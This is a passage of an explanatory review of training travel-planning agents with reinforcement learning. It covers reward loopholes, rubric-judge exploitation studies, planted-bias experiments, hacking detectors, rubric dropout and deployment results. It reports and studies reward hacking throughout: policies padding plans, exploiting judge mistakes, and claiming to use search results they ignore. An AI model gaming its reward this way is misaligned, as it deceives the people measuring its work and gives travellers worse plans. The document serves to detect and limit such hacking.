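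The finished agent does not seem to have done much of this. In human reviews of 50 real requests, up to half the plans from the untrained and imitation-trained models contained factual errors, compared with under 20% after reinforcement learning.

The penalty in Cheng and colleagues' *Behavior2Trip* creates a similar incentive. An attempt loses 1 point if any tool call produces an error. If each call has a 3% chance of an error, an agent that makes ten calls loses 0.26 points on average, while one that makes three loses 0.09.

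Rewarding the agent for each search is a poor solution. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that uses tools to gather evidence when judging long answers. The model searched too little when the researchers rewarded only its final judgement, and too much when they also rewarded tool use regardless of the result. They settled on rewarding tool use only when the final judgement is correct.

An agent can run even a relevant search without using the result. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking" in research agents trained mainly on their final answers, and attributes it to the difficulty of observing whether an agent uses the evidence it retrieves. In one example, an agent states in its reasoning text that it has found the information it wanted, while an agent trained to link its reasoning to the evidence marks the same tool response as unhelpful and tries another tool. For travel,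 this suggests crediting a search only if the plan passes and uses something from the result. ArenaRL's rubric has no such condition, and scores the breadth of an agent's searches separately from its answer.

### What no rule covers

A reward without these loopholes can still accept a plan that fails on the day. *Using AI to plan your trip?* (Ullman, 2026) gives the example of an itinerary for Zion National Park in Utah that has the traveller leave St. George at eight o'clock and start hiking at the Temple of Sinawava at nine. If the map shows an hour's drive to the park's visitor centre, the drive alone takes up the whole hour. During the shuttle season, private cars can't use the scenic drive through the canyon, so the traveller still has to park, wait for a shuttle and ride it to the start of the hike.

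TripScore would treat the plan as a morning hike in an open park, since none of its published checks covers parking or a shuttle. Under DeepTravel's reward, the agent might request a route to the visitor centre and accurately report the one-hour result, which would satisfy the turn-level judge. The trajectory-level judge might detect the problem if the underlying model has information about the shuttle. The agent could also find out about the shuttle by searching the web, but that would add another turn that has to pass.

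A developer who knows about the shuttle can easily add a rule with its season and an allowance for the wait, but it is hard to know which rules are missing. Ullman also describes a trip to Hawaii by Michelle Jensen, who runs a travel business. Storms had left some attractions open only on certain days, so Jensen checked each attraction's website and gave the current schedules to Claude, which arranged the stops around them. A reward that relies on stored opening hours would have counted visits to closed attractions as valid.

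A reward can also fail to account for a traveller's needs. *TREK* (2026) tests 15 agents on trips for 13 types of traveller, whose requests include only some of their needs. The strongest agent, based on GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. Meeting unstated needs was the most widespread difficulty. The benchmark can use code to check whether a plan meets these needs because its developers wrote them into each traveller's profile. But if a real traveller doesn't mention a bad knee and nobody has recorded it, a reward can't check whether the plan allows for it.

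### Testing a reward by changing a plan

An auditor can look for both kinds of failure by making one change to a plan at a time:

1. Take a plan that the reward scores highly, and change one thing that matters to a traveller or one thing that doesn't.
2. Before rescoring it, write down whether a traveller would find the new plan better, worse or much the same.
3. Rescore the plan, several times if the reward uses a model judge, and compare the result with the prediction.
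4. Where they disagree, show both plans to people who might take the trip, without the scores, and ask which they prefer.

These changes test for several of the problems above:

| Change | Likely view of a traveller | Result that suggests a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Move the Zion hike from 9:00 to 10:30 to allow for the shuttle | Better | The score stays the same |
| Remove the hotel search from the trajectory and invent a price | Worse | The score stays the same or rises |
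| Delete the text that recommends the plan | Much the same | The score falls |
| List one museum visit as two consecutive visits | Much the same | The score rises |
| Remove every activity from the second day | Worse | The score stays the same or rises |

The changes need to be large enough for people to agree about them. Even travel experts often disagreed about TripScore's pairs of plans, so one reviewer's opinion of a subtle change is weak evidence about the reward.

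Even a slightly wrong result can affect training, because GRPO enlarges small differences when the plans in a group are otherwise alike. The 0.004 gained by deleting three sights could decide which plan training reinforces. The auditor should also repeat the tests on plans from late in training, which may contain tricks that nobody thought to look for in the formula.

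## How training exploits rubric judges, and how to detect and limit it

Most of the controlled experiments on how models exploit rubric judges come from medicine, science and general writing, and none of those described here trained a travel-planning agent. Their results apply to itineraries only if a model judge scores free text against written criteria, as in DeepTravel and ArenaRL but not in TripScore's rule-only training. The judge must also make some of the same mistakes repeatedly, and the policy must write text that triggers them often enough for GRPO to reinforce it. Some failures come from the rubric rather than the judge, and these matter only if travellers care about something the rubric leaves out.

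Most travel rewards that use a model judge probably meet these conditions, but the effects could be larger or smaller than in medicine. The medical rubrics in these experiments average about 30 criteria, while DeepTravel's trajectory-level rubric has six. A travel judge can also check fares and timetables against tool responses, which gives an agent fewer opportunities to earn reward with invented facts.

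### Comparing the training judge with a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. The training judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned.

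They trained the model with two judges in each field, the small GPT-4o-mini and the larger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared both judges with the majority vote of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
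|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Every 25 training steps, the panel scored the model's answers to 300 test questions in each field. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

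To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge credits ten new criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, but the widening gap between the two scores supports the view that exploitation is growing here.

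The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. The exploitation rate in medicine rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models didn't avoid the problem.

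The panel isn't a perfect reference either. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel's members all scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally, so some of GPT-OSS-120B's disagreements with the panel may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A judge that looks only slightly worse on a fixed test can lead to much more exploitation in training.

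### Three mistakes that the policy learns to use

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They used one language model to describe why the judge had failed in each case and another to sort the descriptions into categories. The itinerary examples below are hypothetical.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Itinerary equivalent |
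|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a hotel near the river with free cancellation. The hotel is near the river, but its booking is non-refundable. |
| The judge treats something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks how the traveller will reach the hotel from the airport. The plan lists the landing and the check-in, and the judge assumes a taxi. |
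| The answer is on the right topic but doesn't meet the criterion | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a vegetarian dinner. The plan recommends a restaurant known for local food. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions for both judges, and those proportions changed little during training. A travel team can therefore look for the same three mistakes whichever judge it uses.

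Instructions alone may not prevent these errors. The grading prompt told the judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, yet partly met criteria were the largest category of error. Splitting a compound criterion in two is safer because the judge then has to give a separate verdict on each part, such as free cancellation. To limit credit for content that is only implied, the prompt could require the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion, and code could confirm that the sentence appears in the plan. Code can also check cancellation terms or a restaurant's menu category directly if the tool data includes them.

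### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled ten answers to each test question, and measured how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

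The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the model can see the rubric. If the model learns during training to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops closing, the model has probably stopped learning what it was meant to learn from the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing a checkpoint by this signal lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, while choosing by the training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The tests used single answers without tool calls, so a travel team would need to adapt the method, for example by leaving out tokens returned by the tools.

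In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.25 when the model saw only the question and 0.75 when it also saw the rubric. Reinforcement learning with the weak judge never raised the question-only score above 0.38. If a travel rubric consists mostly of general criteria, such as leaving time to rest after a long journey, putting them in the agent's instructions is worth trying before training, because it takes little work and may achieve more.

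### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also score well by meeting every criterion in ways that make the answer worse. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained medical model with answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel made the comparison twice, once with the rubrics and once without. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

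On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The weighting of the rubrics is probably the reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to avoid something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. This may be because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down slightly from 51.6%.

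This evidence has weaknesses. The judges without the rubric still received detailed instructions, including one to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may have increased their preference for the untrained model. No humans compared the answers, and the link with the rubrics' weights is only a correlation. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers grew less, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

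The same problem could arise in travel planning if a rubric rewards famous sights, local food, a backup plan and practical tips, but has only one criterion against overloading a day. A policy could raise its score by adding a ninth stop, two backup restaurants and a page of packing advice. The plan would then be worse for the traveller even though the judge assessed every criterion correctly. DeepTravel's six questions carry some of this risk because they cover whether the plan is complete and includes a backup, but not whether it contains too much.

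Overall quality fell less with a stronger judge, but it still fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a judge will make or when the policy will find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting the mistakes themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is:

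biased reward = clean reward + 0.5 × b

The clean reward is an ordinary judge's score from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The model is trained only on the total, but the researchers can track both parts separately.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and a set of instruction-following tasks, with four planted preferences: certain words, a warm closing tone, a fixed format, and praise for the answer itself. They counted hacking as having started once both the gap between the two rewards and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

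The model learned to hack the judge in six of the eight runs. Of the other two, one rewarded a warm tone in instruction-following tasks and the other a fixed format in medical answers. The model did not learn to use either feature in the time available. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover. A run without hacking therefore doesn't show that a judge has no loopholes, because the model might find them with longer training.

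Hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. It started between steps 68 and 116 for warm closings and favoured words, but at steps 460 and 478 for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that the first shortcuts in travel planning may look like good service, such as a reassuring closing line. Hacking also started earlier with a larger bonus. For favoured words in medical answers, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

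The damage depended on which feature the reward favoured. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the clean reward raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. This strengthens the case for hiding TripScore's written recommendations from the judge.

### Finding the onset in training logs

CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because the researchers know roughly when each run went wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language-model agent that reads training logs. It has access to the training step, the request, the answer, the rubric and the total score, but not the clean reward or the planted preference. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, writes code to count how often it appears, and narrows down the step where the count starts to rise.

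They compared it with a simpler monitor that uses the same language model. This monitor reads three answers and the reasoning behind them at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judges each step separately.

| Task and planted preference | Hacking starts | RHDA's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, warm tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Medicine, favoured words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
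| Instructions, favoured words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

RHDA detected hacking in all six runs, and in five of them its estimate of when the hacking started was within 16 steps. Its estimate for the sixth, the fixed-format run, was 82 steps late, but that shortcut spread gradually, and its start could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443 depending on which threshold in the researchers' range was used. General coding agents also detected hacking in every run, but their total error in estimating the start was larger. RHDA cost about five US cents per run in language-model fees.

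These results don't show how often RHDA raises a false alarm, because the comparison left out the two runs without hacking. RHDA also sometimes found the right step but named the wrong cause. In the medical run that rewarded favoured words, it labelled the problem as growing length, although its evidence included the planted phrase "feel free". A person therefore needs to read the answers before changing the reward. Each run also had only one planted preference, and most of these left obvious traces in the text. A policy that slowly learns to overload its itineraries would be harder to catch.

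A team can follow the same steps by hand. It can look for a suspicious pattern in late, high-scoring plans, count how often the pattern appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then examine the training steps where the count rises. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints shows that something changed but not when, so the team can't tell which checkpoint to return to.

### Dropping criteria at random

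A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose removing a random part of the rubric each time:

1. For each request, choose a random share of the criteria to drop, always keeping at least three.
2. Score every attempt at that request on the criteria that remain, dividing by their total weight.
3. Draw again at the next training step, and use the full rubric for all evaluation.

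The judge has to score every plan in a group on the same criteria, because GRPO compares the plans' scores with each other. It can still mark all the criteria in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

Suppose a travel rubric has six equally weighted criteria: practical tips, a summary of each day, rest after long journeys, nearby stops on the same day, a reason for each choice, and an alternative for rain. Plan A meets only the first, plan B meets the last four, and plan C meets none. The table shows the three plans' advantages under the full rubric and under three possible draws of three criteria each.

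| Criteria that count | Plan A: tips only | Plan B: four criteria | Plan C: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −0.39 | 1.37 | −0.98 |
| Tips, rest, nearby stops | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Summary, rest, nearby stops | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Tips, summary, rest | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Adding a tips section always puts a plan ahead of plan C under the full rubric, but with dropout it does so only in the half of draws that keep the tips criterion. Plan B beats plan C in every draw, because no draw can remove all four of plan B's criteria.

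However, the shortcut is still rewarded on average. Dropout shrinks every plan's expected advantage by the same proportion before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it mainly makes the reward for a single-criterion shortcut less consistent. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition about why dropout helps, not as an established mechanism.

They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average scores Claude gave between steps 400 and 600, as percentages.

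| Model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are larger and more consistent than those in medicine, which may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of the runs in the table, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2 and the second scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout.

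Criteria dropout mainly limits the damage from training too long. The 8B science model's score peaked near step 200, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped. By step 600, it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with it. Stopping near the peak would have helped far more than dropout did, but a team can only find the peak if it measures quality independently.

With half the criteria dropped during training, the 8B medical model's reward on the full training rubric fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%, and the 8B science model's rose slightly. When 60% were dropped, the medical model scored 27.7 in a test, lower than without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to represent a good answer. Based on these tests, Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. A short travel rubric leaves less room for dropout, since dropping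 half of six criteria already reaches the minimum of three. A team should also exempt feasibility checks from dropout, or a plan with an invented hotel could sometimes earn full reward.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric asks both for a relaxed pace and for days that aren't rushed, dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both only about a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. In the six reported comparisons, it raised scores from the stronger judge by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. But the 2.8-point gain, for the 4B medical model, comes from the second of two pairs of runs. In the first pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than independent dropout.

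### How well judges recognise a bad trajectory

The experiments so far scored written answers, but a travel judge may also have to read a long series of tool calls. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this task with Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories from agents using a wide range of tools. The judge has to pick the better of two attempts at the same task. The worse one is often plausible, such as an otherwise good attempt with an arithmetic mistake or a dropped constraint in its budget.

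A panel of language models decided which answers were correct. Two people independently judged 80 of the planning pairs, and their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's κ of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table shows how often four of the judges picked the right planning trajectory.

| Judge | One request, easy | One request, hard | Conversation, easy | Conversation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
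| Qwen-Plus | 84.6% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Inf-ORM 70B, a trained reward model | 79.9% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 45.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. No judge in the study scored above 69% on hard conversations, but with only 73 such pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. GPT-5 did worst of these four on hard conversations but best of all the judges at recognising when an agent should refuse an unsafe request, so general ability is a poor guide to how well a model will judge itineraries. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

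The judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens, but several did worse than chance above 32,000. A judge comparing two trajectories as long as Wu and colleagues' TravelPlanner examples would have to read more than 20,000 tokens. A long planning conversation could easily exceed 32,000.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also describe mistakes that matter for travel:

- **Outdated constraints.** When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred an agent that completed the original plan. A traveller who switches from flying to taking the train could get a well-researched flight.
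- **Credit for effort.** On tasks that needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that called them anyway. ArenaRL's credit for broad searching could reinforce this habit.
- **Credit for retrying.** Judges tended to reward any retry after an error, even when the agent repeated exactly the same failed call.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among finished attempts. When Qwen-Plus chose among four attempts on a separate tool-use benchmark, the agent scored 55.1, compared with 49.3 for a random choice and 61.5 for a perfect one. This kind of selection doesn't train the agent, so the agent can't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A team with a judge of this quality could use it to select itineraries for travellers before risking it as a training reward.

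### A monitoring procedure for a travel team

Before training, the team should set aside a few hundred real requests and a stronger judge from a different model family that never supplies the reward. It also needs a second rubric written by different people, and human raters to compare plans without seeing either rubric. Held-out requests alone aren't enough, because scores on them can keep rising while the policy games the reward, as Penaloza and colleagues found.

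The team should also test the training judge on its own data. As in Plan-RewardBench, the team can take good trajectories, leave the tool calls and responses unchanged, and alter one detail in the final plan, such as the total cost or a constraint the traveller has since changed. It should also test the judge on the three rubric mistakes described above. If the judge often misses one of them, the team should fix the criterion or move the check into code, then run the perturbation audit from the previous section on the whole reward.

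During training, the log should include the step, request, tool calls and responses, itinerary, total reward, and the judge's verdict and explanation for every criterion. It also helps to track plan length, stops per day and the most common phrases in high-scoring plans, along with DeepTravel's warning signs of short responses and few turns. If plans keep getting longer while their feasibility stays the same, someone should read them.

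Both judges should score the same plans from the held-out requests every 25 to 50 steps. This is affordable if the sample is small. With 16 requests per step and eight attempts at each, 50 steps need 6,400 calls to the training judge. Scoring 100 plans with a judge that costs 20 times as much adds the equivalent of 2,000 of those calls, or about 31% to the judging cost. A larger sample is worth the cost when the team is choosing between checkpoints.

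The team should stop training when the stronger judge's score has stayed below its peak for several checks, and keep the checkpoint from the peak. It can't rely on the training reward, which was highest at or near the end of all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. The stronger judge can also miss a decline if its rubric is incomplete, so people should compare plans from the current policy with plans from before training at least every few hundred steps. With 100 comparisons, a 60–40 split is only just distinguishable from an even one, so detecting a smaller preference takes more comparisons.

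The pattern of scores suggests which problem to fix:

| Training judge's score | Stronger judge's score, same rubric | People's preference, no rubric | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Levels off or falls | Levels off or falls | Weak judge |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Incomplete rubric |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | None yet visible |

Replacing a weak judge with a better one was the most effective remedy in these experiments. If a better judge costs too much, the team can split compound criteria, require quotations, replace some criteria with code, and randomly leave out 30% to 50% of the other criteria at each training step. This dropout has been tested mainly with a weak judge, and it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

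An incomplete rubric needs new criteria, particularly ones that deduct points. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains agents on expert rubrics that separate required, bonus and penalty criteria. A travel rubric could require a feasible route, give a bonus for a good rainy-day alternative, and penalise overloaded days and unsupported claims. The reasons people give for rejecting high-scoring plans are a good source of penalties. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts and describes this as complementary to dropout.

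After changing the judge or the rubric, the team should restart training from a checkpoint saved before the decline. A policy that already fills every plan with tips and spare restaurants may produce no simpler plans for the new reward to reinforce.

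## Whether higher rewards mean plans that travellers prefer and use

A rise in reward is weak evidence of a better trip. In the medical experiments, for example, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. An expert's choice between two plans is stronger evidence of quality, and a traveller's decision to accept a plan is stronger still. The traveller's verdict after the trip would be the best evidence.

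Trip.com and DiDi have given customers planners trained by reinforcement learning and published the results. Alibaba's Amap team also reported a gain in its tests, but in a business metric it didn't define.

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | TripScore at Trip.com | DeepTravel at DiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | Average reward on test requests | Pass rate with the training judge |
| Human reviewers | Experts' choices against GPT-5.4 | Annotators' verdicts on seven criteria |
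| Travellers' acceptance | Share of plans accepted in a live test | Not reported |
| Experience on the trip | Not reported | Not reported |

### How much reinforcement learning added to the reward

Qu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,094 feasible plans written by GPT-5.4. They then trained the SFT model further in two separate ways, with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In RFT, the model writes five plans for each request and learns to imitate the one with the highest reward.

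The table shows results on 1,000 minimal requests. The last column follows from the fixed scores that TripScore gives infeasible plans.

| Model | Feasible plans | Average reward | Average reward of feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, untrained | 35.4% | −0.72 | 3.06 |
| 14B, SFT | 77.3% | 1.70 | 2.87 |
| 14B, SFT then RFT | 79.2% | 1.83 | 2.89 |
| 14B, SFT then GRPO | 80.3% | 1.87 | 2.89 |
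| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 1.69 | 2.94 |

Training with SFT and then GRPO raised the model's reward by 2.59 points, of which 2.42 came from SFT. GRPO added the other 0.17, and RFT, which is simpler to run, added 0.13 when used in place of GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, RFT did as well as GRPO (1.26 and 1.25).

About 0.15 of GRPO's 0.17-point gain came from producing feasible plans more often, and only about 0.02 from higher scores among the feasible ones. The untrained model has the highest average in the last column, probably because it produced feasible plans only for the easier requests.

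GRPO made a larger difference on free-form requests, although the training set contained none. The 14B model's reward rose from 1.89 after SFT to 2.20 after GRPO, while RFT lowered it to 1.83. The gain again came from more plans being feasible. Their share rose from 65% to 71%, while the implied average reward of feasible plans fell slightly, from 3.57 to 3.52. These scores need some caution, because in a separate comparison of feasible free-form plans, Qu and colleagues give the GRPO model an average of 2.42, which is hard to reconcile with 3.52.

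These results come from one training run per model, so a gap as small as the one between RFT and GRPO might not reappear in a second run.

A system without any training earned the highest reward on minimal requests, 2.36. In this system, GPT-5.4 revised each plan up to three times using feedback from TripScore's own rules. Each plan took 103 seconds, compared with 15 for the GRPO model. TripScore doesn't count waiting time, so the slower system looks like the better product on reward alone.

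### What experts preferred

Qu and colleagues then compared the 14B models' plans with GPT-5.4's plans for the same requests. Three experts judged each pair, and Qu and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both plans were feasible and all three experts agreed. The table gives GPT-5.4's win rate, first according to the TripScore reward and then according to the experts, so lower figures are better for the 14B models.

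| Opponent of GPT-5.4 | Minimal, by reward | Minimal, by experts | Free-form, by reward | Free-form, by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.6% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 78.5% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 54.9% | 65.9% | 61.4% |
| SFT then RFT | 51.5% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| SFT then GRPO | 45.9% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 51.3% |

The reward and the experts ranked the four models in the same order on both kinds of request. This supports TripScore more strongly than its 60% agreement with experts on individual pairs, because some of the errors on single pairs cancel out in an average. However, the models with more training also ranked higher, so any measure that tends to rise with training would have given the same order.

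On minimal requests, GPT-5.4's win rate fell by 22.4 points, of which 15.2 were due to SFT and 7.2 to GRPO. The 7.2-point drop could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues don't give the number of pairs, but a win rate of 47.7% with their p-value of 0.628 would fit roughly 110 to 150. With that many pairs, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The same p-value means that the difference between the GRPO model and GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. A result near 50% is also to be expected, because the 14B model learned to imitate plans written by GPT-5.4, and a perfect imitator would win half the time. The comparison would show that GRPO made the model better than GPT-5.4 only if GPT-5.4 won clearly less than half the time.

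The win rates also depend on which pairs were compared. The untrained model produced feasible plans for only about a third of minimal requests, so its comparison covers a different and probably easier set of requests than the others. Dropping pairs on which experts disagreed also makes differences look larger. GPT-5.4 won 70% of the remaining pairs against the untrained model. If experts agreed unanimously on 59% of pairs, as they did when calibrating TripScore, and the rest would have split evenly, its win rate across all feasible pairs would be 62%.

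### Whether users accepted the plans

Trip.com tested the GRPO model in its planning app against the closed model that had previously served all users.

| | Previous model | GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Itineraries generated | 425,784 | 113,783 |
| Itineraries accepted | 7.35% | 16.1% |
| Acceptance of plans that met the stated constraints | 18.9% | 32.6% |

The difference is too large for sampling error to explain, given about 539,000 itineraries. This is also the only result in either project that depends on what travellers did. Trip.com later replaced the old model completely.

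The acceptance rates in the last row are higher than the overall rates, so they presumably cover only plans that met the constraints. If so, at most 49% of the GRPO model's plans and 39% of the previous model's met them. With larger shares, the accepted plans in this group alone would outnumber all accepted plans. The GRPO model's acceptance rate is 2.2 times the previous model's overall but 1.7 times in this row, so part of the overall gain may come from meeting the constraints more often.

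The test compares two complete services, and at least four differences between them could have affected acceptance:

- **The base model.** The new service runs on Qwen3-14B and the old one on a closed model that the paper doesn't name.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The new model had learned from GPT-5.4's plans before GRPO began, and SFT produced most of the improvement in both the reward and the expert comparisons.
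- **Speed.** On the benchmark, the GRPO model took 15 seconds per plan and GPT-5.4 took 25. If the old service was similarly slow, some users may have left before their plan appeared.
- **The users.** Qu and colleagues call this an A/B test, but they don't describe how they divided users between the models or whether both ran on the same dates.

A live comparison between the SFT model and the GRPO model would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. If travellers accepted 15% of the SFT model's plans, a test with about 17,000 plans from each model would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16.1% with the GRPO model. Trip.com's app receives roughly 10,000 requests a day, so the test would take about four days.

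### Why acceptance is not satisfaction

Qu and colleagues define acceptance only as users "accepting the generated plan", which might mean saving it, booking something from it or pressing a button. In each case, the user decided before travelling. Someone could accept the Zion itinerary described earlier and discover only on the morning of the hike that it left out the shuttle time.

A useful plan can also count as a failure. A traveller might note down two restaurants and a day trip from the plan, close the app and have a good holiday, but the log would contain no acceptance.

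Retries complicate the figure further because it counts plans rather than users. A user who generates five plans and accepts only the last has an acceptance rate of 20%, while one who settles for the first plan has a rate of 100%. Yet the user who kept trying may be happier with the result. Acceptance per user, reported with the number of plans each user generated, would be easier to interpret.

Acceptance would be a risky training reward because a policy could raise it by leaving out inconvenient details, such as a long transfer, or by writing more persuasive recommendations.

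### DeepTravel in DiDi's app

DiDi put DeepTravel's 32-billion-parameter agent into its business-travel app in June 2025. Ning and colleagues had annotators use seven criteria to judge the agent's itineraries for real requests from the next three months.

| Criterion | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Understands what the traveller wants | 92.85% |
| Covers flights, hotels and transport | 98.04% |
| Can be carried out in practice | 87.63% |
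| Offers bookable, accurately priced options within company policy | 84.42% |
| Arrives quickly, with clear reasons | 92.16% |
| Fits the traveller's history and preferences | 76.62% |
| Contains no invented facts | 84.42% |
| **Overall** | **82.58%** |

Ning and colleagues say that an itinerary passes only if it meets all seven criteria. If so, the overall rate can't be higher than the lowest rate in the table, 76.62%. If failures on the seven criteria were unrelated, only about 40% of itineraries would pass. The overall figure also doesn't match the average of the seven rates, 88%.

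The most likely explanation is that the annotators didn't apply every criterion to every itinerary. Ning and colleagues drew samples of 200 for human checks. The figure for personal requirements matches 59 out of 77 and the one for completeness 50 out of 51, but no single sample of 200 or fewer can produce both percentages. The annotators may have skipped the question about personal requirements when a traveller had none. The overall rate would then combine easy requests with harder ones, and at most 76.62% of travellers with personal requirements would have received a passing plan.

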